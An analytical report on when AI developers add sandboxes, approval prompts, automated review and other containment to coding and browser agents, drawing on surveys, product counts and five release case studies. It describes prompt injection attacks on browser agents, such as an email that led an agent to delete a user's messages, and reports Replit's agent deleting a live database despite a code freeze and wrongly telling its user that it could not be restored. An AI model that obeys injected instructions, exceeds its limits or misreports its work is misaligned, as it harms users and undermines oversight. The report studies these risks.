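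All three companies had difficulty with Windows. Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside a Linux environment on Windows because the existing Windows tools suit web browsers better than general programming. As of May 2026, Anthropic still listed a native Windows version of its sandbox as planned. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the Windows version of OpenAI's agent had no sandbox in September 2025. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give the agent full access.

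OpenAI and Anthropic each faced the same rivals on Windows as on other systems, and an accident there would do about as much damage. The main difference was how hard the sandbox was to build, so engineering difficulty probably explains much of the variation in when the controls arrived. It doesn't explain why the companies offered their agents on Windows before the sandbox was ready. They could have waited, though one drawback would have been losing Windows customers.

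### Who pays for automated review

Automated review avoids most of the setup but needs extra computing. When Anthropic launched it, the company warned that it might slightly affect cost and speed. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for the checks on four subscription plans, and a week later it made automated review the default on those plans.

According to Anthropic's documentation, separate review requests still count towards usage for other customers, namely those who use enterprise accounts, API accounts or cloud providers. When Anthropic's server performs the review as part of the agent's ordinary call to the model, there is no separate request to count.

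A visible charge can lead customers to question a control even if the total is small. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's customer forum, a Codex customer reported that automated review accounted for far more of the month's 12,092 model turns than the models the customer had chosen. The customer asked whether the feature could be turned off. The bill had made the safety control look wasteful, although turns are a poor measure of cost because a check may be much shorter than a turn of programming.

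Anthropic removed that reason to refuse the checks by paying for them. It presumably expects to gain more from wider use than it spends on computing. Customers who pay by the amount of text processed spend more when their agents run longer, and customers on a fixed subscription may move to a larger plan. The decision is therefore evidence of a private return, though Anthropic may also have wanted to reduce accidents. It also shows that a developer can change who pays for a control without a change in law.

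### The rising cost of waiting

Anthropic's engineers argue that the more capable an agent is, the greater the loss from not deploying it. The company's own use of Claude is an example. In May 2026, the engineers wrote that a year earlier they would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but that such access was now routine and made Anthropic's programmers more productive.

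The engineers separate the chance of a failure from the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but greater capability and wider access have increased the possible damage. The agent's work has also become more valuable. If the developer can cap the damage, it can gain that value without accepting the growing risk. If it can't, it should hold the product back. The engineers give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too dangerous to release generally in April 2026.

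This is a sound reason to build containment, but it also makes waiting for containment more expensive. In the invented example from the single-developer models, the developer would wait for a sandbox if the share of losses was above 54%. Doubling both the profit and the possible losses raised that threshold to about 60%. A more capable agent can therefore make a developer want a sandbox more but be less willing to delay release for it.

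A control that attracts customers similarly strengthens the incentive to add it, but not the incentive to delay release until it is ready. Suppose the sandbox in the example also increases the company's profit by $125,000 a week. Over the remaining 40 weeks of the year, this adds $5m, which covers the whole cost of the retrofit. Even a developer that bore none of the accident losses would have no financial reason to leave the sandbox out. But the sandbox is ready after 12 weeks whether the company waits for it or releases at once, so the extra profit doesn't encourage delay and the 54% threshold doesn't change.

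Sales give the developer a reason to wait only if few people would buy the agent without the control. If the company could earn at most about $170,000 a week before the sandbox was ready, instead of $1m, waiting would cost it no more than retrofitting, even if it bore none of the losses. Claude Code didn't meet that condition, since programmers adopted it with only approval prompts. Claude Cowork may have, because an agent that depended on such prompts would have been much harder to sell to office workers.

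## Counts of controls in agent products and surveys of companies

Claude Code's records cover one product from one developer. Researchers have also counted the controls in dozens of other agent products, and companies that use agents have answered surveys about how they restrict them. The counts show which controls are common but reveal much less about when or why developers added them.

### Controls in 21 products

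*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins (add-ons for existing agents) as of April 2026. It sorts the controls that involve a person into five categories.

| Category | What the person does | Papers | Systems (of 21) | Plugins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Sets which tools, files and networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 | 6 |
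| Runtime approval | Accepts or refuses an action when the agent proposes it | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Policy specification | Writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labelling | Marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Describes the task; software checks the agent's actions against it | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The 21 systems include finished coding agents, such as Codex and Cursor, and toolkits that programmers use to build agents, such as LangChain. Wang and colleagues chose systems that were "widely used" but set no numerical threshold. They took the details from official documentation, engineering blogs, safety reports and public accounts of incidents. Two researchers independently classified a random 20% of the papers and systems and agreed on a common scheme. One of them then classified the rest while the other spot-checked the results, so the classifications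 of most products depend on one person's judgement.

The count of 14 for policy specification is probably too high, because the detailed list behind it covers only 11 products. Of its 14 entries for production systems, three are for Claude Code and two are for Cursor.

Wang and colleagues also say that the categories academics study most have no production use, which is a stronger claim than their counts support. Policy specification has the most papers and is common in products. Trust labelling and intent anchoring have 13 papers between them but appear in no products, while the two controls most common in products have nine papers in total.

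Wang and colleagues' count of zero for intent anchoring depends on a narrow definition. Claude Code's automated reviewer compares proposed actions with what the user asked for, which is very close to intent anchoring, and it was already available to some business customers at the time of the count.

All 21 teams kept a person involved, but they may not have made this choice independently, because developers can see and copy each other's products. Some may also include approval prompts mainly because the prompts are cheap to build or shift blame to the user. The spread of human approval may therefore not be a natural experiment showing that human judgement is the more reliable foundation, as has been claimed.

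The counts also don't distinguish strong controls from weak ones. Scope configuration ranges from a list of permitted commands to a separate virtual machine, so 16 is not the number of products with a sandbox. Of the 14 policy entries, five rely on the agent's model to follow written instructions. A malicious web page that causes the model to ignore those instructions would defeat these rules but not rules enforced by separate software.

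### What developers disclose about 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger count, describing 30 agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. The team used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and kept those that were publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skill. Each agent also had to be popular or come from a prominent or highly valued developer. The final list has 12 chat products with agent features, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses set up their own agents.

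Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, demonstrations and the products' interfaces, and at least one other researcher reviewed each entry. They ran no experiments, so the Index covers what developers disclose, not how the agents behave.

| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Developer documents a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Command-line agent asks before sensitive actions such as editing files | 3 |
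| Browser agent asks only before high-risk steps such as payments | 4 |
| Developer documents a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about outside safety testing | 23 |

The two rows on approval together don't include every agent that asks for permission. HubSpot's business platform, for example, requires approval by default when a customer sets up an agent's actions, although agents that start automatically can run without it.

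Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, for a total of 240 across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with 8% of the other 1,110 fields. The share of safety fields without public information was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. No developer left all eight fields empty, but the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in only one each. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight.

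Some of these gaps may be harmless. One of the eight fields lists results on standard ability tests and another lists known incidents, so an agent with no reported incidents could add to the total.

Developers disclose more about formal certificates than about tests of the agent itself. Five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance with a recognised standard, such as one for information security, while 25 had no published safety results. This would make sense if business customers ask for certificates but rarely ask how an agent behaves under attack. It may also reflect cost, since one certificate can cover a whole company, while a test of an agent applies to one product and soon goes out of date.

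### Documented, available and switched on

An empty field can mean that a developer has no sandbox or that it has not publicly described its sandbox. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" when they could confirm that something was absent and "None found" when they found no public information. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as "withholding" evidence of their safety practices. "Withholding" implies that the evidence exists, which the Index cannot establish.

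Manus shows that documentation and reality can differ. Its single filled safety field appears to be the one for incidents, because it is among the eight agents with a known incident or security concern, so the sandboxing field would be empty. Yet a few months later, Wang and colleagues recorded that Manus runs each session in an isolated virtual machine. Manus may have added or documented the virtual machine in between, or the two teams may have read different pages or required different amounts of detail.

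Developers had four weeks to correct their entries. About 23% replied, and only four of the 30 agents received substantive comments. A developer with a good sandbox could easily have gotten credit for it by replying, so a gap that remained is slightly better evidence of a missing control than if developers had not been asked. It is still weak evidence, because a company may ignore an academic's email for many reasons.

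A documented control may also be switched off. Claude Code's optional sandbox, for example, counts as present in both studies. Seven of the 13 business platforms in the Index offered optional safeguards but had no documented sandbox, so each customer had to decide how much protection to set up.

Wang and colleagues compare what products do before the user changes any settings:

- Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, start with tight restrictions, which users can relax.
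- Claude Code and Cursor start in between, allowing some actions and asking about others.
- Aider, an open-source coding agent, has no sandbox.

Strict defaults can loosen with use, because most products permanently widen what the agent may do when a user clicks "always allow". Wang and colleagues found only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, that supported narrowing those permissions again. A count of defaults therefore describes an agent's permissions less accurately after long use.

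An optional sandbox takes engineering time to build but loses the developer few customers, since anyone who finds it annoying can leave it off. A sandbox that is on by default may interrupt every user's work. A developer worried about losing business might therefore build the sandbox, document it and leave it off by default. A researcher counting documented sandboxes would count that developer the same as one that turned the sandbox on for every user.

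### What companies report about their own agents

Surveys can reveal practices that public documents don't mention. But most are run by companies with something to sell, and they mainly cover companies that deploy agents, some of which also build their own.

Dataiku (2025), which sells software for building and managing AI systems, reported that 52% of data leaders had delayed or blocked an agent because they could not adequately explain its decisions, and that only 19% always required agents to "show their work" before approval. According to Tech Touch Asia's *Dataiku* (2025), Harris Poll questioned 812 people online in August 2025, all of them in eight countries and in senior posts at companies with annual revenue of about $1 billion or more.

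The 52% figure is evidence that deployers do hold agents back, but the question concerned explainability, so it doesn't show that they were waiting for a sandbox or an approval step. The 19% figure may also be less bad than it sounds, because a company that requires an explanation for payments but not for calendar entries would have to answer that it doesn't "always" require one.

In the same survey, 73% said that senior executives underestimate how hard it is to make AI reliable before it goes into use. Of all the results in these surveys, this one comes closest to explaining why controls are late. Guerreiro and colleagues' model predicts that such optimism would delay controls even at a company that paid for all its accidents. But data leaders have an interest in this answer, since it supports giving them more time and money.

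The widely repeated claim that over half of British firms have had an agent "go rogue" comes from Dataiku's 2026 survey. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports that Harris Poll questioned 685 chief information officers in the same eight countries. In the UK, 53% had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% overall. If the UK supplied the same share of respondents as in 2025, the British sample was only about 86 officers, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

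IT Brief UK reported that, in the earlier survey, 43% of British data leaders had delayed or blocked an agent in the past year, compared with 58% in the US and 59% in France and Germany. The British were the least likely to wait, and in the later survey they reported many more incidents than average. This is consistent with waiting preventing accidents, but the two surveys questioned people in different jobs, and probably at different companies. British firms may also have used more agents, or been quicker to notice and admit a problem.

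Small differences in survey wording can greatly change the results. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by EMA, an industry research firm, in which the share of enterprises with a misbehaving agent was more than double Dataiku's 31%. EMA counted agents that had acted beyond their intended scope, whereas Dataiku counted only breaches that affected the business or its customers. An agent that opened the wrong folder without doing damage could count in EMA's survey but not in Dataiku's.

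The same problem affects figures on human approval. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without a person's permission and that 49% can audit everything their agents do. The 70% could include both companies whose agents sort email and companies whose agents pay invoices. The 49% figure is more worrying, because an organisation that can't reconstruct what its agents did will struggle to learn which controls it needs.

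Some deployers may not know that they have anything to control. Reco, a security company, found that four in five AI tools run without oversight from the IT department (Muncaster, 2026, *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*). The figure covers all AI tools, not only agents, and Reco benefits when companies worry about unapproved software. Still, when employees start using an agent on their own, their employer can restrict it only after deployment, whatever the employer's incentives.

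### Firms that limit agents because they fear accidents

Other surveys suggest that many deployers are cautious from the start. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a study of 500 large organisations by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research, an advisory firm. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rule-based tasks. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and 16% said their security systems could readily handle threats specific to agents. The study concludes that containment, not the agents' ability, currently limits their use.

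If that is right, developers are losing sales because they lack good containment, and a developer that solved the problem could win customers from the other 88%. But a company can say it is uncomfortable without being willing to pay for a better sandbox, and the study doesn't show how many would pay. Companies may also keep agents on simple tasks because those are all they need automated, or because their data is too disorganised for anything harder. Infosys also sells services that help companies adopt AI.

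There are signs that companies became more cautious during 2026. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026), an article in the technology publication VentureBeat, reports on the publication's own monthly surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% allowed some changes to live systems without human review if automated tests passed, or were preparing to allow this within a year, down from 75% in July. That is a surprisingly large fall for one month, and a different mix of respondents could explain part of it. The figures also combine companies that had already removed human review with companies that only planned to, so the fall may reflect changed plans more than restored controls.

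*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries by Sinch, which sells communications software. Of those surveyed, 74% said their company had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after deployment. The most common trigger was the exposure of customers' data, followed by false answers or risk to the brand. In 16% of cases, the company could not work out what had gone wrong.

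Data leaks were the leading reason for companies to withdraw an agent, even though they mainly harm the people the data describes. Some of the harm to third parties evidently also affects the deployer, through lost trust, legal risk or both. Whether it affects the developer too depends on whether the deployer cancels its contract or just changes the agent's settings.

Among organisations with the most mature rules for managing AI, the rollback rate was even higher, at 81%. This doesn't mean good management causes failures. Companies that monitor their agents closely discover more problems, companies with more agents have more to withdraw, and some companies probably wrote better rules because an earlier agent had failed.

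Cautious customers push a developer to build containment early only if they refuse to buy the agent without it. If they buy it anyway and add their own restrictions, they prevent some accidents that might have embarrassed the developer, which gives it less reason to hurry. The surveys show plenty of caution but rarely distinguish customers who refuse to buy from those who buy and add restrictions.

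### Why dates matter more than totals

Staufer and colleagues found nine documented sandboxes, but that count doesn't show whether developers added them before or after launch. If every developer added a sandbox exactly nine months after launch, and 21 of 30 agents were less than nine months old, the count would be nine. It would also be nine if nine developers had built sandboxes before launch and the other 21 never intended to build one.

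The first case is realistic, because developers released or substantially updated 24 of the 30 agents in the Index during 2024 and 2025. In a fast-growing market, many new products can lower the share with a control even while every developer is adding controls faster than before.

The Index also covers only publicly available agents, so it omits any that a company is holding back until the sandbox is ready. That makes developers as a group look less patient than they are. On the other hand, the rule excludes agents that companies use only internally, often with fewer safeguards.

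Comparing the two editions of the Index doesn't solve the problem. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition, found the same general pattern of ample information about what agents can do and little about safety. But it covered 67 agents under different rules, and the second edition kept only nine fields unchanged, so a difference between the two could come from the choice of products or the wording of the fields.

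A single count can still show the latest date by which a control was added. Anthropic first released Claude Code on February 24, 2025, and made it generally available on May 22. The Index lists its sandbox as documented by the end of that year, so the sandbox arrived at most about ten months after the first release, or seven months after general availability. The relevant release date depends on whether an early preview counts as deployment.

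A proper history would record the dates of each product's first internal use, first outside user and general release, and the dates when each control became available and became the default. Researchers could then compare how long different products took to add controls. If incentives are the main cause of delay, delays should be longest where accidents mostly hurt third parties and where a rival has just launched a similar agent. If the main cause is engineering, they should be longest for the controls that are hardest to build, as seems to have happened with sandboxes for Windows.

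Such comparisons could still mislead, because developers may put their strongest controls on their most dangerous products. Sudden outside changes would provide better evidence. For example, a new court ruling might make developers pay for more of the harm their agents cause without making sandboxes easier to build. If adoption of controls then sped up only in the affected countries, incentives would be the likely reason.

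Part of this record already exists. Developers of seven of the 30 agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI, publish the code that surrounds the model, and public code archives normally date every change. Staufer and colleagues also archived the web pages they used, so others can check what a developer disclosed at the time. The date of first internal use is the hardest to recover because usually only the developer knows it.

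## Case reports of agents released to customers

Counts and surveys rarely show when or why a developer added a control, but there is enough public evidence about five releases in 2025 and 2026 to compare their timing and reasons. Replit and Amazon added controls after an agent had damaged a live system. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a browser agent to a small group with controls already in place. Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, from general release.

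### Controls added after an accident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with the agent on Replit, a commercial AI platform for building software. Nine days in, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the agent deleted the app's database of executive contacts. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The Stack reproduces his public complaint, dated July 18.

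Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on July 20. According to NDTV, he called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. He also said Replit had begun to separate each app's development database from the one that serves real users. Fortune (2025) adds that Replit was improving its tools for restoring data and building a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent had told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data himself. The accident therefore left him with lost time and worry, and Replit with a refund to pay and some bad publicity.

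Before the accident, the freeze depended on the agent's model following an instruction. Separate databases work whatever the model does, and they are an ordinary precaution in software engineering. Replit started introducing them within two days of the accident, so the cost of delay does little to explain why it lacked them. In the invented example from the single-developer models, a control that took a week to build would cost $1m in lost profit, and the sandbox would cost $12m. Replit may have underestimated the danger or put new features first. It may also have already half built the separation, in which case the two days are weak evidence of how hard it was to build.

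The Amazon case is more disputed. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025 and also used it internally. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers let Kiro change a live system in mid-December and it deleted and recreated the system's environment. A tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was down for 13 hours.

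Amazon attributes the outage to "user error", saying a badly configured role gave an engineer too much access. It says that the same thing could have happened with any tool, that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Kiro asks for authorisation by default. But employees told the Financial Times that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that nobody had required a second person's approval, which such changes normally need.

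These accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. In both, a person's broad permissions let an agent alter a live system, and AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to such systems. The remaining disagreement is whether the user or the AI was to blame. Amazon has a commercial interest in the answer because, as GeekWire notes, it sells these agents to customers. A default approval prompt helps the company's case because Amazon can say the user removed the protection.

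The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company. The December outage is better evidence because Amazon confirms it happened.

Externalities do little to explain that outage, because AWS was both the developer and the deployer, and its customers lost little more than access to a spending report. But the people who decide how an agent is used may not bear the harm it does to their company. Employees said Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely tracked whether they did. A manager judged on adoption benefits when engineers use an agent freely, while another team may have to repair the damage. Nothing shows that the target caused the outage, but models that treat a firm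 as a single decision-maker leave out this incentive.

### Browser agents released to a few users

Agents that read web pages are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI tested for this before it released Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, on January 23, 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, of 31 attack scenarios that had fooled older versions, 62% worked with no defences and 23% still worked against the final model. In another test, a separate monitoring model, which pauses the agent when it detects an attack, caught all but one of 77 attempts.

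OpenAI also measured ordinary mistakes. In 100 typical tasks without safeguards, the agent made 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

OpenAI launched Operator with containment and approval controls. The agent used a remote browser, which kept it away from the files on the user's computer. It asked for approval before making purchases or sending emails, refused banking transactions, and paused on email sites if the user stopped watching. OpenAI deliberately made the first version overcautious. In a standard test, it avoided needless refusals 55% of the time, compared with 90% for the latest version of GPT-4o, the chatbot model on which Operator was based.

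OpenAI says Operator's approval requests cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Operator requested approval in 92% of the cases that needed it, so the 90% figure appears to depend on users catching every mistake they are asked about. Participants in Yan's experiment refused only about 60% of excessive actions. If Operator's users caught mistakes at that rate, the reduction would be about 55% (92% × 60%).

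OpenAI first released Operator only to Pro subscribers in the United States. It said in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it would extend access to other plans once it was confident about safety at scale. OpenAI merged the agent into ChatGPT 175 days after the launch, on July 17.

Worries about prompt injection had reportedly delayed even the limited release. Landymore's *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI held back while Microsoft and Anthropic released agents. Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude surprised some OpenAI employees, since Anthropic had mainly advised developers to isolate its agent from sensitive data. The Decoder notes that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, also criticised Anthropic's release. This evidence is second-hand and partly anonymous, and people at a company behind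 its rivals have a reason to describe lateness as caution. But the explanation is believable because the published tests show a serious problem that OpenAI knew about.

OpenAI soon treated developers much as Anthropic had. In March 2025 it offered the model behind Operator to selected developers, who could use it outside a browser. OpenAI acknowledged that a successful attack could do more damage there. It supplied a ready-made container, extended some of Operator's safety checks to these developers, and advised them to isolate the agent and review its actions. Developers had to set up the isolation that ordinary users got as part of the product.

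Anthropic was more cautious when it released a browser agent to its subscribers. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a trial with 1,000 users on Anthropic's Max plan. Willison (2025) dates the trial to August 26, 2025. The agent worked inside the user's own browser, so it was less isolated than Operator. Users chose which sites it could access, and it asked permission before making purchases, publishing content or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked it from financial services and other high-risk types of site.

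Anthropic tested the agent with 123 attack cases. In one, a malicious email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". Both figures come from an experimental autonomous mode, which Anthropic did not recommend, so the danger was probably lower for someone who used the normal settings and read the requests for approval.

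The cap on users probably prevented more harm than the technical defences did. The defences halved the success rate of attacks, whereas releasing the agent to 1,000 people instead of a million would reduce the number exposed by 99.9%. A cap also costs little to build, but the developer gives up nearly all the sales. Guerreiro and colleagues' model predicts overlarge test groups, but Anthropic's was small. The company also asked people with safety-critical or otherwise sensitive set-ups not to take part.

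Competitors were already offering AI in browsers, which Anthropic said made its safety work more urgent. Perplexity, an AI search company, had a browser called Comet. According to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, an Ars Technica story, an attack could make Comet start password recovery for a user's Gmail account, and Perplexity's fix didn't fully solve the problem. This is weak evidence that Perplexity was less careful, because Anthropic's agent also failed more than a tenth of its tests. A proper comparison would require knowing what controls Comet had at its release and how many users it had then.

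Anthropic made its agent generally available on every paid plan more than nine months after the pilot began. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* suggests that better models, more than better filters, made this possible. On a new, harder test, attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time, and the best filters of November 2025 lowered this only to 16.7%. With the later Opus 5, the rate was 3.8% without extra safeguards and zero with newer filters and an automated reviewer. Spending more on filters in 2025 might therefore not have sped up the full release by much.

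In the general release, users also no longer have to approve every action, because the automated reviewer checks each one. The pilot's early controls were partly a stopgap until a model could resist attacks.

OpenAI launched its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025 without waiting for prompt injection attacks to become very rare. Two months later, Nolan (2025) reported the company's view that some of these attacks will likely never go away. If a developer expects a flaw to be permanent, waiting for a complete fix would mean never releasing the product, so the developer has to decide how much risk to accept.

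### A model withheld from general release

With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic worried less about the model's mistakes than about people using it to attack computer systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on April 7, reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations, including companies that maintain important software, only for defensive security work. According to a footnote, Anthropic's own safety policy did not require it to withhold the model from everyone else.

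Most of the possible harm would have fallen on third parties. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical programme partner's software could affect more than 100 million people. A developer that cared only about its own losses would have had a fairly weak reason to hold the model back, so this case counts against the simplest version of the incentive argument.

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations and said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later, 63 days after the original announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with added filters that passed risky requests to a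 weaker model. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, or it may have decided that weaker safeguards were enough.

Anthropic expected the filters to divert some legitimate scientific and security work at first, and many users complained that they were too broad. To detect misuse, Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, which it said "carries real costs for us with customers" (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

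The safeguards didn't satisfy the US government either. On June 12, three days after the release, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because it had learned of a way around the filters. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, so the interruption lasted 19 days. The safeguards had lost Anthropic some customers' goodwill and had not prevented an even more disruptive withdrawal.

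Some observers doubted that safety was the real reason for withholding Mythos Preview. Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that some suspected Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers, although the company said its motive was purely safety. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to people who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing.

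The release of Fable 5 helps to test these explanations. A shortage of computing capacity could explain the limited access in April and the high price in June, which was double that of Anthropic's Opus models. It doesn't explain why Anthropic filtered requests by subject. Marketing could explain dramatic warnings, but it doesn't easily explain filters that annoyed paying users. Safety was therefore probably a real reason, even if others contributed. The filters also served Anthropic's commercial interests, because they covered distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), which helps competitors.

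### The five releases compared

For the two accidents, the dates in this table run from the harm or the first complaint to a new control, while for the cautious releases they run from the limited release to a wider one.

| Release | Controls at the start | What the developer knew | What went wrong | Who bore the cost | What followed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent | Written instructions; backups | Unclear | Deleted a live database | Lemkin; Replit | Separate databases, from 2 days after the complaint |
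| Kiro, used inside AWS | Approval by default, but an engineer had broad permissions | Such changes normally needed a second approval | A 13-hour outage of one service | AWS; customers in one region | Mandatory peer review; date not published |
| Operator | Remote browser, approvals, refusals, monitor; US Pro users only | 23% of test attacks still worked | Errors and successful attacks in tests | Users, through refusals and waiting; OpenAI, through lost sales | Merged into ChatGPT after 175 days |
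| Claude for Chrome | Site permissions, approvals, blocked sites; 1,000 users | 11.2% of test attacks still worked | Successful attacks in tests | Customers who waited; Anthropic, through lost sales | General release after more than nine months |
| Mythos Preview | About 50 approved organisations; security work only | The model could find and exploit unknown flaws | Government order against its successors | Excluded customers; Anthropic, through lost sales | Public version with filters after 63 days |

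Replit and AWS added familiar controls. Software teams have long kept test data apart from live data and had a second person check risky changes. The browser agents needed defences that nobody had yet perfected, so their delay was partly technical. Unlike the sandboxes for Windows, the late controls in this group were therefore among the easiest to build.

In all three cautious releases, the developer had also studied the danger beforehand and published its findings. Measuring a risk may make a company take it more seriously, since managers find it harder to ignore a 23% failure rate than a vague concern. But a company that already cares about safety is also more likely to run the tests, so the tests may not have caused the caution.

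### Reputation, liability, customers and competition

Concern for its reputation best explains how fast Replit acted after the accident. A well-connected customer had complained publicly, and Masad replied publicly two days later. This concern doesn't explain why the databases shared an environment in the first place, unless Replit thought such an accident was very unlikely. Concern for reputation is also consistent with the reported delay of Operator, because OpenAI had a famous consumer brand and an agent that emptied someone's bank account would have made headlines.

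A smaller accident may do little commercial harm. Amazon (2026) announced that the number of developers using Kiro more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, when the outage became public. Kiro might have grown even faster without the story, and Amazon chose which figure to report. Still, the case gives AI developers little reason to expect a brief outage of a minor service to ruin sales.

The type of customer explains much of the difference between products from the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave developers a browser or computer-use model with advice about isolation, but built more protection into the versions for ordinary subscribers. The clearest example is Anthropic's Chrome agent, which the company kept from most subscribers during its pilot even though attacks succeeded against it less often than against the older tool Anthropic already offered. Replit is an exception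 because its product also attracts people with little knowledge of software, who most need protection that doesn't depend on their own judgement.

Competition had mixed effects. OpenAI reportedly delayed Operator even though it was behind its rivals. It then released the agent while nearly a quarter of test attacks still worked. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) reports that Perplexity launched a rival assistant the same day. Waiting may also have let OpenAI learn from Anthropic's earlier release, as firms do in Choi and colleagues' model, although no public account says it did.

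A lack of competition probably made it easier for Anthropic to be cautious with Mythos Preview. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. Even counted from June, that lead was about three to six times as long as Anthropic's 63-day delay. If a rival had been ready to release an equally capable model in April, Anthropic would have lost more customers by waiting and protected fewer people. Its decision is therefore good evidence that a leader will sometimes wait, but much weaker evidence about what it would do in a close race.

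Liability is the hardest motive to assess. OpenAI's legal team contributed to its assessment of Operator's risks, but none of the companies publicly gave fear of lawsuits as a reason for its choice. Companies rarely would, because such a statement could help the people suing them. Government pressure is easier to see. After the June order, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to new models for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points to Anthropic's federal contracts and planned share listing as reasons to avoid another conflict. These pressures could explain the company's behaviour from July onwards, but they explain its behaviour in April less convincingly.

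A simpler explanation fits the Kiro case better than any of the four motives. AWS wanted its engineers to use AI and hadn't applied its normal approval rule when they did. Replit may also have overlooked the risk, perhaps never deciding to accept it because nobody there had thought it through. Incentives still matter in such cases, since they affect how hard a company looks for problems. But neither accident shows a developer weighing the burden of a control against other people's losses and choosing to omit it.

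### Which cases become public

Five cases can't show how often developers delay controls, because journalists report accidents and pay little attention to agents that work without incident. Suppose developers release 1,000 agents and half have good containment. If 2% of the uncontained agents and 0.4% of the contained ones cause an accident that reaches the news, the public will hear of ten accidents involving uncontained agents and two involving contained ones. A reader might conclude that five in six agents lack containment, when only half do.

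Many cases of caution may never become public. A company that delays an agent for three months while it builds a sandbox may not announce the delay, because competitors would learn that the product is unfinished. Operator's delay became known through leaks. Anthropic publicised its restrictions on Mythos Preview, which also let it show potential customers how capable the model was. The known examples of restraint are therefore mostly ones that somebody had a reason to disclose.

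Publicity may also affect how quickly a developer adds a control. Lemkin had a large enough audience to get a chief executive's attention over a weekend. A customer whose complaint nobody noticed might have waited months for the same fix, and researchers would probably have no record of the incident.

Even a known accident may not be recorded as involving AI. Fortune (2026) describes internal Amazon documents that originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, that reference was deleted before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents in its retail business involved AI tools, and that AI didn't cause it. A count of AI accidents would therefore depend on which account it used.

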